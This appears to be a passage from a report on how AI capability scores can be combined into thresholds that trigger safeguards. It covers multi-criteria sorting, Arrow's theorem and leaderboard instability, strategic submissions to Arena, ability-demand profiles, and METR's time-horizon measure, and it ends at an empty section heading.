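Nobody wants to choose from trillions of rules one by one, so analysts usually describe a rule with weights. In multi-criteria decision analysis, *sorting* means assigning each option to one of several ordered categories by comparing it with a fixed standard. ELECTRE TRI, which Yu proposed in 1992, is a well-known sorting method, and MR-Sort (majority rule sorting) is a simpler form of it. To use MR-Sort with two categories, an evaluator needs a boundary profile with a bar bᵢ for each ability, weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a required majority λ. A system with scores aᵢ triggers the rule when

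(sum of wᵢ over all abilities where aᵢ ≥ bᵢ) ≥ λ

The evaluator can add a veto, which blocks the trigger if any score falls below a set minimum, however good the others are.

In MR-Sort, a weight is the number of votes an ability gets, whereas the weights in an average set how many points on one ability make up for a point lost on another. MR-Sort counts passing a bar by 1 point the same as passing it by 50, so ordinal scales are enough.

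GPT-5's ten scores on the AGI test, as percentages of full marks, were 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. With equal weights and the same bar for every ability, MR-Sort gives the following verdicts.

| Bar | Bars passed | λ = 50% | λ = 60% | λ = 80% | Any λ, with a veto below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 of 10 | triggers | triggers | triggers | no trigger |
| 40 | 8 of 10 | triggers | triggers | triggers | no trigger |
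| 50 | 5 of 10 | triggers | no trigger | no trigger | no trigger |
| 70 | 4 of 10 | no trigger | no trigger | no trigger | no trigger |

The result depends heavily on the bar. Three of GPT-5's scores are exactly 40, so raising the bar from 40 to 41 cuts the number of passes from eight to five. At a bar of 50, the verdict also depends on whether a "majority" means at least half or more than half.

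GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so the veto alone settles every row. Because a veto can exempt a dangerous system that has one serious weakness, the opposite rule suits safeguards better. It sets a second, higher bar on one ability, and a system that passes this bar triggers the safeguards whatever its other scores are. Company policies that set a separate trigger for each danger work in much the same way.

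Weights cannot express every sensible rule. Suppose drafters want safeguards for a system that can both design and produce a pathogen, or both find and exploit software flaws, but not for one with only a single skill from each pair. The weights for designing and producing must add up to at least λ, as must those for finding and exploiting, so the four weights total at least 2λ. But the weights for designing and finding must add up to less than λ, as must those for producing and exploiting, so the same four weights total less than 2λ. No weights satisfy both requirements, so the drafters would have to list the combinations that trigger safeguards.

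The full version of ELECTRE TRI also gives support for scores slightly below the bar. For each ability, the evaluator sets an indifference threshold q and a larger preference threshold p. A system that misses the bar by q or less gets full support on that ability, one that misses it by p or more gets none, and in between the support is (aᵢ − bᵢ + p) / (p − q). With a bar of 50, q = 0 and p = 20, each of GPT-5's scores of 40 gets half support. This raises its total support from 50% to 65%, enough for a required majority of 60%. Vetoes are also gradual. An objection begins when a score is more than p below the bar and grows until, at a distance v, it reduces the total to zero. If v is 40, GPT-5's zero for memory storage, which is 50 below the bar, still blocks the trigger.

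This avoids sudden jumps at the bar, but giving half support to a score of 40 assumes that the distances between 30, 40 and 50 are meaningful, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee. The evaluator must also set many more numbers. For ten abilities and two categories, there are 51, compared with 21 for MR-Sort without a veto.

Ersek Uyanık advises analysts to ask decision-makers to judge concrete cases rather than ask them for these numbers directly, because the same weight means different things in different methods. For example, analysts could ask whether a system that passes only the bars for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning would need safeguards. The number of cases makes this difficult, since ten abilities give 1,024 combinations of passes and fails. She found question sequences that minimize the average number of questions, but only for up to four criteria.

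### Tests as voters

Setting a boundary is contentious, so evaluators may prefer to compare systems with one another. The obvious method is a majority vote for each pair, in which the model that does better on more of the tests wins. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong, using results on formal logic questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

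| Place | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Majority voting across the three measures therefore produces a cycle, an effect the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects when they searched over sets of three measures of accuracy and efficiency. Cycles may be rarer among tests of ability alone, since answering quickly or briefly often reduces accuracy.

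A rule that required new safeguards whenever a model beat its predecessor on most tests would not work if models formed a cycle, with each beating the one before it. A developer that started with GPT-4 could release GPT-3.5, then Qwen1.5, then GPT-4 again, and each release would count as an advance.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet all of the following conditions if there are at least three models and at least two tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains these conditions in terms of voters.

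- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of rankings on the tests.
- Ordering: the result is a complete ranking with no cycles.
- Weak Pareto: a model that is ahead of another on every test is ahead of it overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no single test always decides the overall order.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how those two rank against each other on each test.

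Pairwise majority voting fails the ordering condition because it can produce cycles. Many leaderboards avoid cycles by ranking models on their win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that they win across all tests, but this violates independence. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tests and three models, then add a fourth model, D.

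| Number of tests | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. After D joins, B has 19 wins and A has 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, a slip that does not affect the order.) B now leads, even though the order of A, B and C relative to each other has not changed on any test. D is worse than B on all nine tests, so B's developer could have broken the tie by entering a worse model of its own.

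This also happens with real models. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history questions by their average place for accuracy, time and length, Claude 3 Opus came third. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

### Why a fixed boundary avoids the problem

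Sorting avoids this dependence on rivals because each system's verdict depends only on its own scores and the boundary. If A meets enough of the thresholds, adding D to the comparison does not change that. Arrow's theorem does not apply because sorting gives each system a yes-or-no verdict instead of ranking them all. Sorting also uses information that the rankings leave out, which is the level on each scale at which performance becomes good enough to matter.

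Someone must supply that information, and the result can seem odd when two systems are compared directly. Suppose there are three tests, each with a bar of 50, and passing two triggers safeguards. System A scores 51, 51 and 0, while system B scores 100, 49 and 49. A triggers safeguards and B does not, although B outscores A on two of the three tests. This happens because the rule ignores how far each score is from its bar.

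The boundary must also stay fixed. If a law applied to "the top tenth of released models", or to any model better than its competitors' best, a developer's obligations would again depend on what others released. A boundary based on human performance can also change over time, unless the drafters tie it to a stated year.

### Diverse benchmarks and stable ones

Arrow's theorem shows that problems are possible but not how much they occur in practice. Zhang and Hardt measured this for benchmarks that combine several tests. They examined seven that average scores, including MMLU, and eleven that use win rates. For each benchmark, they calculated *diversity*, which is 0 if every test ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings are as different as random ones. They also measured *sensitivity*, which is how much the final ranking could move after changes that should not matter.

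For win-rate benchmarks, the researchers ranked the top fifth of models alone, then searched the rest for the models that would most change that ranking if added. For benchmarks that average scores, they considered replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which keeps the models in the same expected order on that test but shrinks the gaps between them. They then searched for the amount of this noise in each test that would most change the overall ranking.

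More diverse benchmarks were less stable. Diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of model pairs that switched order in benchmarks that average scores, and at 0.61 in those that use win rates. OpenLLM, a leaderboard that combined tests as different as mathematics and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could switch. SuperGLUE, whose language tests are similar to one another, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its pairs could switch. In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models could move at least one leading model by half the length of the ranking or more.

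These results come from a deliberate search for the worst case, so ordinary changes would have smaller effects. For averages, the noise is also more relevant than it sounds, because randomising half of a test's answers halves the gaps between models on it, which has the same effect on the ranking as halving the test's weight. Zhang and Hardt therefore showed, in effect, that the more the tests disagree, the more the ranking depends on the weights, which is also a problem for anyone averaging an uneven profile.

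Their data date from early 2024 or before, but later work on other collections of tests found similar fragility. *BenchScope* (2026) applied 10,000 random sets of weights to a leaderboard with six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of cases, and 23 models came first at least once. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

Gordienko and colleagues ask when the trade-off disappears. They drop Arrow's first condition, since real measures do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Single-peakedness is one pattern that prevents cycles. It holds when the models can be ordered along a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks models lower the further they are from its own best point on the line. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking that does not depend on irrelevant models. The pattern held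 across all 57 MMLU subjects in 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked. An evaluator can run this check before relying on a majority vote, but must repeat it when a new model is added.

Some of the disagreement between tests may reflect unequal practice more than ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed considerably at first but became much more alike after every model had practised the task. If so, better elicitation would make an uneven profile more even without dropping any tests.

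### Splitting criteria and copying models

As with an average, the result of a vote depends on how drafters divide up the abilities. Suppose safeguards start when a system passes more than half the bars. With each bar set at 50, GPT-5 passes 5 of 10, just short of the trigger. If the drafters split reading and writing into two abilities, and do the same with mathematics, GPT-5 passes all four parts because it had full marks in both areas. It then passes 7 of 12, or 58%, and the safeguards start.

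A developer hoping to avoid safeguards would instead split a weak ability into several. Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory storage into three parts, and GPT-5 scored zero on each. If each part counts as a separate ability, GPT-5 passes 5 out of 12, or 42%. Splitting is even more effective under a veto. GPT-5's overall hearing score passes a bar of 50, but if rhythm were a separate ability, GPT-5's zero on it would block the trigger.

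Listing the same bar twice does not change the result under the conjunctive rule, which requires a system to pass every bar, or the disjunctive rule, which requires it to pass at least one. Splitting an ability into different parts can still change the result under either rule.

For rules that count votes, the remedy is to make the parts share the original vote. If each half of mathematics and each half of reading and writing gets half a vote, GPT-5 is back to 5 out of 10. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) extends this to tests that are similar but not identical. A benchmark's designer measures the distance between each pair of tests, and tests that are close together share weight. Adding a near copy of one test then has almost no effect on the weights of distant tests. However, the paper leaves the choice of distance measure to the designer, so a developer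 could still argue that two closely related tests are far apart.

Double counting also happens by accident. On the leaderboard in *BenchScope*, two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, yet each counted in full. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) studied 51 models on 12 benchmarks. Merging two pairs of near-duplicate benchmarks moved 22 of the models by at least three places in the ranking.

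Developers can copy models as well as criteria. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It uses these votes to estimate a quality R for each model, assuming that model i beats model j with probability exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)). *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this method a developer with a competitive model gains by submitting an identical copy, provided there are enough models and votes. Each copy gets its own votes, and so its own chance of a lucky score. If n developers have equally good models and one of them enters its model k times while the others enter theirs once, that developer's chance of taking first place rises from 1/n to k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers and five entries, it rises from 10% to 36%.

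The effect on rankings can be large because the models are closely matched. At the time of the study, the top model beat the one in 20th place in only 58% of votes. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy.

Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models when it submits them. The leaderboard would then lower the score of any model that outscored one its developer had ranked higher. A developer with two identical models would have to guess in advance which would be luckier, so the second copy would bring almost no advantage. Some voting rules protect against copies without this step. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that under the Ranked Pairs rule, copies do not change which competitor comes first in a classical election, whereas Elo ratings, used in chess, can be vulnerable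 to them.

### Submitting many models and publishing one

A developer can do still better by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, using data on 2 million votes and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

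Since every score contains some luck, the best of several scores tends to overstate the quality of the model that received it. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models scored between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of private testing, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

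LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

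Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address cherry-picking. The overlapping margins do not resolve that concern either, because a developer who chooses the best result benefits from luck within the margin of error. The possible advantage can be roughly estimated from the margins, which were about 20 points on either side and suggest a standard error of about 10. If 27 identical models each had an independent error of that size, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. This is well below 100 but enough to gain several places, at least until new votes correct it. If the versions really differed, part of the gain would reflect a better model, and LMArena considers helping developers find their best model a benefit of the site.

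A fixed boundary does not prevent selective reporting. With a capability threshold, a developer may want the lowest score rather than the highest. Suppose a system's true ability is one standard error above the threshold. A single test would wrongly put it below the threshold about 16% of the time, but if the developer ran ten independent tests and reported only the worst, the chance would be 82%. Two of the remedies for leaderboards would also work here. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every submitted score, which would let an evaluator average all ten results. A rule modelled on Hays and colleagues' proposal would require the developer to name the test that counts before running any, which would return the chance of a miss to 16%.

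## Ability scales kept separate and matched to tasks

A fixed boundary keeps a trigger independent of what rival developers release, but drafters still have to decide where to put it. They can base it on the share of skilled adults a system outperforms at each ability, or on how much of each ability a dangerous task requires. Either way, they can grade each ability on its own scale, although people who use the grades still tend to add some of them together.

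### Human percentiles and the word "most"

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), classifies AI systems by performance and generality. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. At each level, a system can be narrow, covering a limited set of tasks, or general, covering a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. The paper classifies AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow. It classifies the chatbots of 2023 as only Emerging AGI, because they were Competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. According to Aguilera Briones, Competent AGI was the label closest to earlier ideas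 of AGI, and no public system had reached it.

A general system is assigned the level it reaches on most tasks, but the paper doesn't specify what proportion counts as "most" or which tasks belong on the list. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, and a system is at the 99th percentile on six of them and at the 92nd, 60th, 30th and 10th on the other four. The system is a Virtuoso if "most" means six out of ten, an Expert if it means seven, Competent if it means eight, and Emerging if it means nine. A system with the same percentile on every task would get the same level under all these readings, so the vagueness matters most for uneven systems.

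### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. The indicators cover nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels described in words, and the top level means full equivalence to humans. To reach a level, AI systems must accurately and consistently do what it describes.

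The published ratings put AI between levels 2 and 3 across the scales. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, earned level 3 for language. Hallucinations and a limited ability to learn on the job kept it from a higher rating. AI was at level 2 for manipulation and robotic intelligence. These ratings are too old to judge current systems by. According to Futurium, a European Commission website, updating them was one of the project's two priorities for 2026.

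The other priority was linking the scales to jobs. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (2026) compares the ratings with what each occupation requires and calculates a capability gap. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative work has the smallest total gap. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives figures of 2.0 for production work, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services. The small gap for kitchen work seems odd, since the same indicators put robots at level 2. A total can produce this result because it counts a missing physical ability as one gap among nine, even if nobody could do the job without it. The OECD presents the measure as potential exposure to AI, not a forecast of job losses. A capability threshold built on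 such a total would still have the weakness of any compensatory rule.

### Rating questions by what they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the demands of every test question on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover thinking skills such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. The researchers also record, as a separate number, how hard the answer is to guess.

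For example, a question might describe a girl who leaves a marble in a basket and doesn't see someone move it to a box, then ask where she will look for it. This question could rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated the questions using a written description of each level and three sample tasks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings was 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

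The levels refer to people, but not to percentiles of experts. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Using education statistics, Zhou and colleagues estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They then applied this rule of thumb to every scale. Formally, a question's level is the smallest l for which at least 95% of random samples of 10^l people include someone who answers correctly. (The paper prints "highest", which must be a slip, since a larger sample is always more likely to include a correct answer.)

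### From answers to a profile

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand, and its ability score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

Its overall success rate on the same questions was 62%. If a tester repeated the level 5 questions 500 times each, that rate would drop below 40%, but the ability would remain 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. An ability level therefore depends less on the mix of easy and hard questions than a benchmark score does. It is less reliable at the top of the scale, where Zhou and colleagues had few questions. They also assumed a success rate of zero at level 20 and gave that point half the total weight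 when fitting the curve, so abilities above 5 depend partly on that assumption.

Predicting success on new tasks is the more demanding test of the ratings. Zhou and colleagues collected 15 models' answers to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict success from the ratings alone. They compared it with two predictors that use the wording of the question. The table gives the chance that each method assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The figures are averages over the models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

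| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings held up best on unfamiliar material, which is what a regulator would care about. But for o1, the strongest model tested, the figure fell from 0.85 on individual questions to 0.71 on whole benchmarks. The random forest can also learn any pattern in the ratings, not just whether each ability exceeds the corresponding demand, so its success only indirectly supports a trigger that relies on that comparison.

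### Profiles matched to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted this method in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They began with 18 abilities of their own and had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate about 19,500 benchmark questions. They dropped two abilities on which the raters did not agree. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because hard questions tend to need many abilities at once, which makes the abilities difficult to tell apart.

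| Ability | Questions that need it | Average estimate for six AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 99% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 50% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 36% | 0.29 |

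The estimates are logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7. All six systems, three from Google and three small OpenAI models, had similarly shaped profiles. They differed most in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

Prunty and colleagues had to decide how abilities combine when a question needs several. For each one, they subtract the demand from the system's ability to get a margin, m. A "soft-min" rule then combines the K margins into

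z = α − (1/τ) × log[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The constant α shifts all the probabilities up or down. The setting τ controls how far strengths make up for weaknesses, as the exponent does in a power mean. When τ is close to zero, z depends on the average margin, and when τ is very large, it depends on the smallest.

They chose τ = 1 after trying five values on 20 simulated systems whose true abilities they knew. At that setting, the correlation between estimated and true abilities averaged 0.84, and the lowest of the eight correlations was 0.76, compared with 0.61 when they averaged the margins. But they used the same soft-min rule to generate the answers and to analyse them, so they showed only that they can recover profiles if tasks follow that rule. They left tests on real tasks to future work.

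A threshold would also be hard to apply because raising every ability and lowering α by the same amount leaves the predicted answers unchanged. In simulations, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12 when each system had its own α, but 0.98 when all the systems shared one. A regulator using this method would therefore have to keep α fixed, or the same answers could put a system above the threshold one year and below it the next.

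For the jobs, 410 employees each chose the five activities that mattered most in their work and divided 100 points among the five abilities most essential to each activity. Prunty and colleagues used these points as weights in a geometric mean of a system's abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities. The ranking of the systems barely changed from one activity to another because almost every activity required the same core abilities of planning, memory and language.

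These scores cannot show whether a system is good enough, because employees rated how important an ability is rather than how much of it a job demands. Language might be the most important ability for a receptionist even if the job needs only an ordinary command of it. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rating workplace tasks for their demands, as they did with benchmark questions.

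### A trigger that lists demands

A regulator could do the same for dangerous tasks. It would list the level of each ability that a task demands, and safeguards would start when a system reaches every level on the list. This conjunctive rule resembles sorting against a fixed boundary profile, except that the task determines the required levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyberattack needs four abilities.

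| | Technical knowledge | Planning | Finding relevant information | Modelling other minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack demands | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| System A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| System B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

System A covers the list, so it triggers safeguards. System B knows more and plans better, but it doesn't trigger them because it is one level short at finding relevant information. If the attack has several possible routes, the regulator would need a separate list for each, and covering any one list should be enough to trigger safeguards.

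Whether B really is less dangerous depends on how the abilities combine. The next table applies the soft-min formula to the same numbers, with α set to zero.

| How the margins combine | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 68% | 73% |
| Soft-min, τ = 1 | 66% | 54% |
| Smallest margin | 50% | 27% |

If strengths make up for weaknesses, B is the more dangerous system and the trigger misses it. Even if the weakest ability alone determines success, B succeeds 27% of the time, and an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success. For tasks that people can easily retry, the trigger's bars should therefore be below the rated demands. Drafters would have to specify what success rate worries them and over how many attempts.

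### Whether levels mean the same on different scales

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule of thumb that each extra level makes success ten times rarer among people. The team, which overlaps with Zhou's, took questions from school and reasoning tests with known human results and used AI models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. The estimated factor was about 32 for volume (the scale for how long a task takes), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. On these estimates, going from level 2 to level 4 makes success about 1,000 times rarer on the volume scale and 26 times rarer on the knowledge scale, but hardly any rarer on the comprehension scale.

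The population estimates are uncertain. To check them, Romero and colleagues gave AI models the success rate of one group of test-takers, such as women or older people, and asked them to estimate the rate among all test-takers. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning tests and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. The models' TIMSS estimates correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the groups' own unadjusted rates. The exact factors are therefore doubtful, but the gap between 32 and 1 is large enough to suggest that the scales differ.

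Differences in difficulty between scales can matter less for a trigger based on covering a list than for an average, because the trigger only compares planning ability with planning demands, and so on for each scale. But evaluators still have to compare levels across scales when they measure the profile. Zhou and colleagues measure an ability using questions on which no other demand has a higher level, so if level 4 is much harder on one scale than on another, they may blame the wrong ability for a failure. The soft-min rule also treats a shortfall of one level as equally serious on every scale.

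### Knowing the demands in advance

Zhou and colleagues fixed their list of abilities beforehand. *ADELE technical blog* states the assumption behind this, that a moderate number of basic abilities underlies all cognitive tasks. If a dangerous task needs an ability missing from the list, such as navigation, a system could meet every listed demand and still fail the task, so flagging it as dangerous would be a false alarm.

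A worse error is to list a demand that the system can avoid. Raters tend to describe what a task requires of a person, but AI may do it differently. In Prunty and colleagues' example, people rely on planning and procedural memory (knowing how to do things) to code, while AI systems often succeed through statistical pattern matching. A system could then carry out the task without having every ability on the list. Prunty and colleagues conclude that only observed results can show where such descriptions fail. This is a problem when the task is an attack, because the results might come only after harm is done.

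The existing questions are also a poor guide to long and difficult work. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that required long answers because automatic graders could not mark them reliably. None of the questions in the workplace study reached level 5 on any of the eight merged abilities, and few reached level 4. Zhou and colleagues propose adding levels up to 10, with a second set of descriptions for questions that now rate 5 or more. Until evaluators have such questions, they will have to extrapolate to judge whether a system meets the highest demands.

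### Tools and partners

A profile of a model tested alone can miss what the finished product can do. Prunty and colleagues note that a program that tracks background events can make up for weak object permanence, and that well-designed tools reduce the need to work out what actions are possible. Their own profiles leave out such additions. A trigger should apply to the model with the best tools that an attacker or customer could realistically give it. Evaluators would have to repeat the test when better tools appeared.

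People can also fill a system's gaps. In the example above, system B and a person with level 4 skill at finding relevant information would together meet every demand on the list, even if the person had little technical knowledge. If they can divide the work cleanly, the pair's level on each ability is the higher of their individual levels. For attacks that involve people, drafters could specify what the attacker can already do and list only the remaining demands. But some abilities are hard to delegate. For example, a person who knows no chemistry may not recognise which part of the model's advice is wrong.

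### Gaming the ratings

Because the trigger requires every demand to be met, a developer can avoid it by getting one demand rated a level too high. System A exactly meets the demand for finding relevant information, so a rating of 5 instead of 4 would exempt it. Ratings can differ this much even when nobody is cheating. In the workplace study, the two AI raters were within one level of each other on as few as 74% of questions for some of the retained abilities. GPT-4o gave higher ratings for cognitive flexibility and Gemini 3 Flash for semantic memory, so a developer free to choose the rater could choose the one whose ratings exempt its system. A developer could also exempt a system by adding an unnecessary demand on an ability where the system is weak.

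Developers could also lower a system's measured profile by bundling ten easy sums into one question and marking it wrong if any answer is wrong. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of these bundles, although the arithmetic is no harder. Zhou and colleagues included the volume scale to catch this. A bundle whose volume rating exceeds its arithmetic rating drops out of the arithmetic measurement, but this works only if the rater scores the volume correctly. Multiple-choice questions have the opposite effect, since lucky guesses make a system look more able.

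Regulators could limit this by choosing the raters and fixing the task descriptions and level definitions before testing begins. Where raters disagree about a dangerous task, using the lowest rating for each demand would trigger safeguards sooner but cause more false alarms. These steps would not prevent weak elicitation on a single ability.

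## METR's time horizon: human working time as the common unit

If each ability has its own scale, drafters have many levels to check. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead describes each task by one number, the time a skilled person needs to finish it. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A policy could start safeguards once a system's time horizon reaches a day's or a month's work. Working time also seems to make different abilities comparable, since debugging a program and training a classifier count as equally long tasks if each takes a person an hour.

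### From test results to hours

METR first measures how long tasks take people. The suite it used before November 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people between about a second and 30 hours. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on expert estimates.

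An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's passes and fails. The odds of success are (h/t)^β. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task (odds of 4 to 1), 50% on a 2-hour task, and 20% on an 8-hour task.

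METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the example, this is 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 2 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. RE-Bench has long research engineering tasks, HCAST has a broader range of software tasks, and SWAA has 66 actions that take people seconds. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and leading models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

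### The results of November 2026

Progress has been faster since then. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them.

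Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The old suite contained few long tasks, and models were almost too capable for it to measure. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR's Ajeya Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks helps, but timing humans on them is expensive.

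The 27-hour figure also covers only tasks whose answers a program can check, so a threshold based on it would leave out the judgement that much research requires. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

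### Whether hours measure ability

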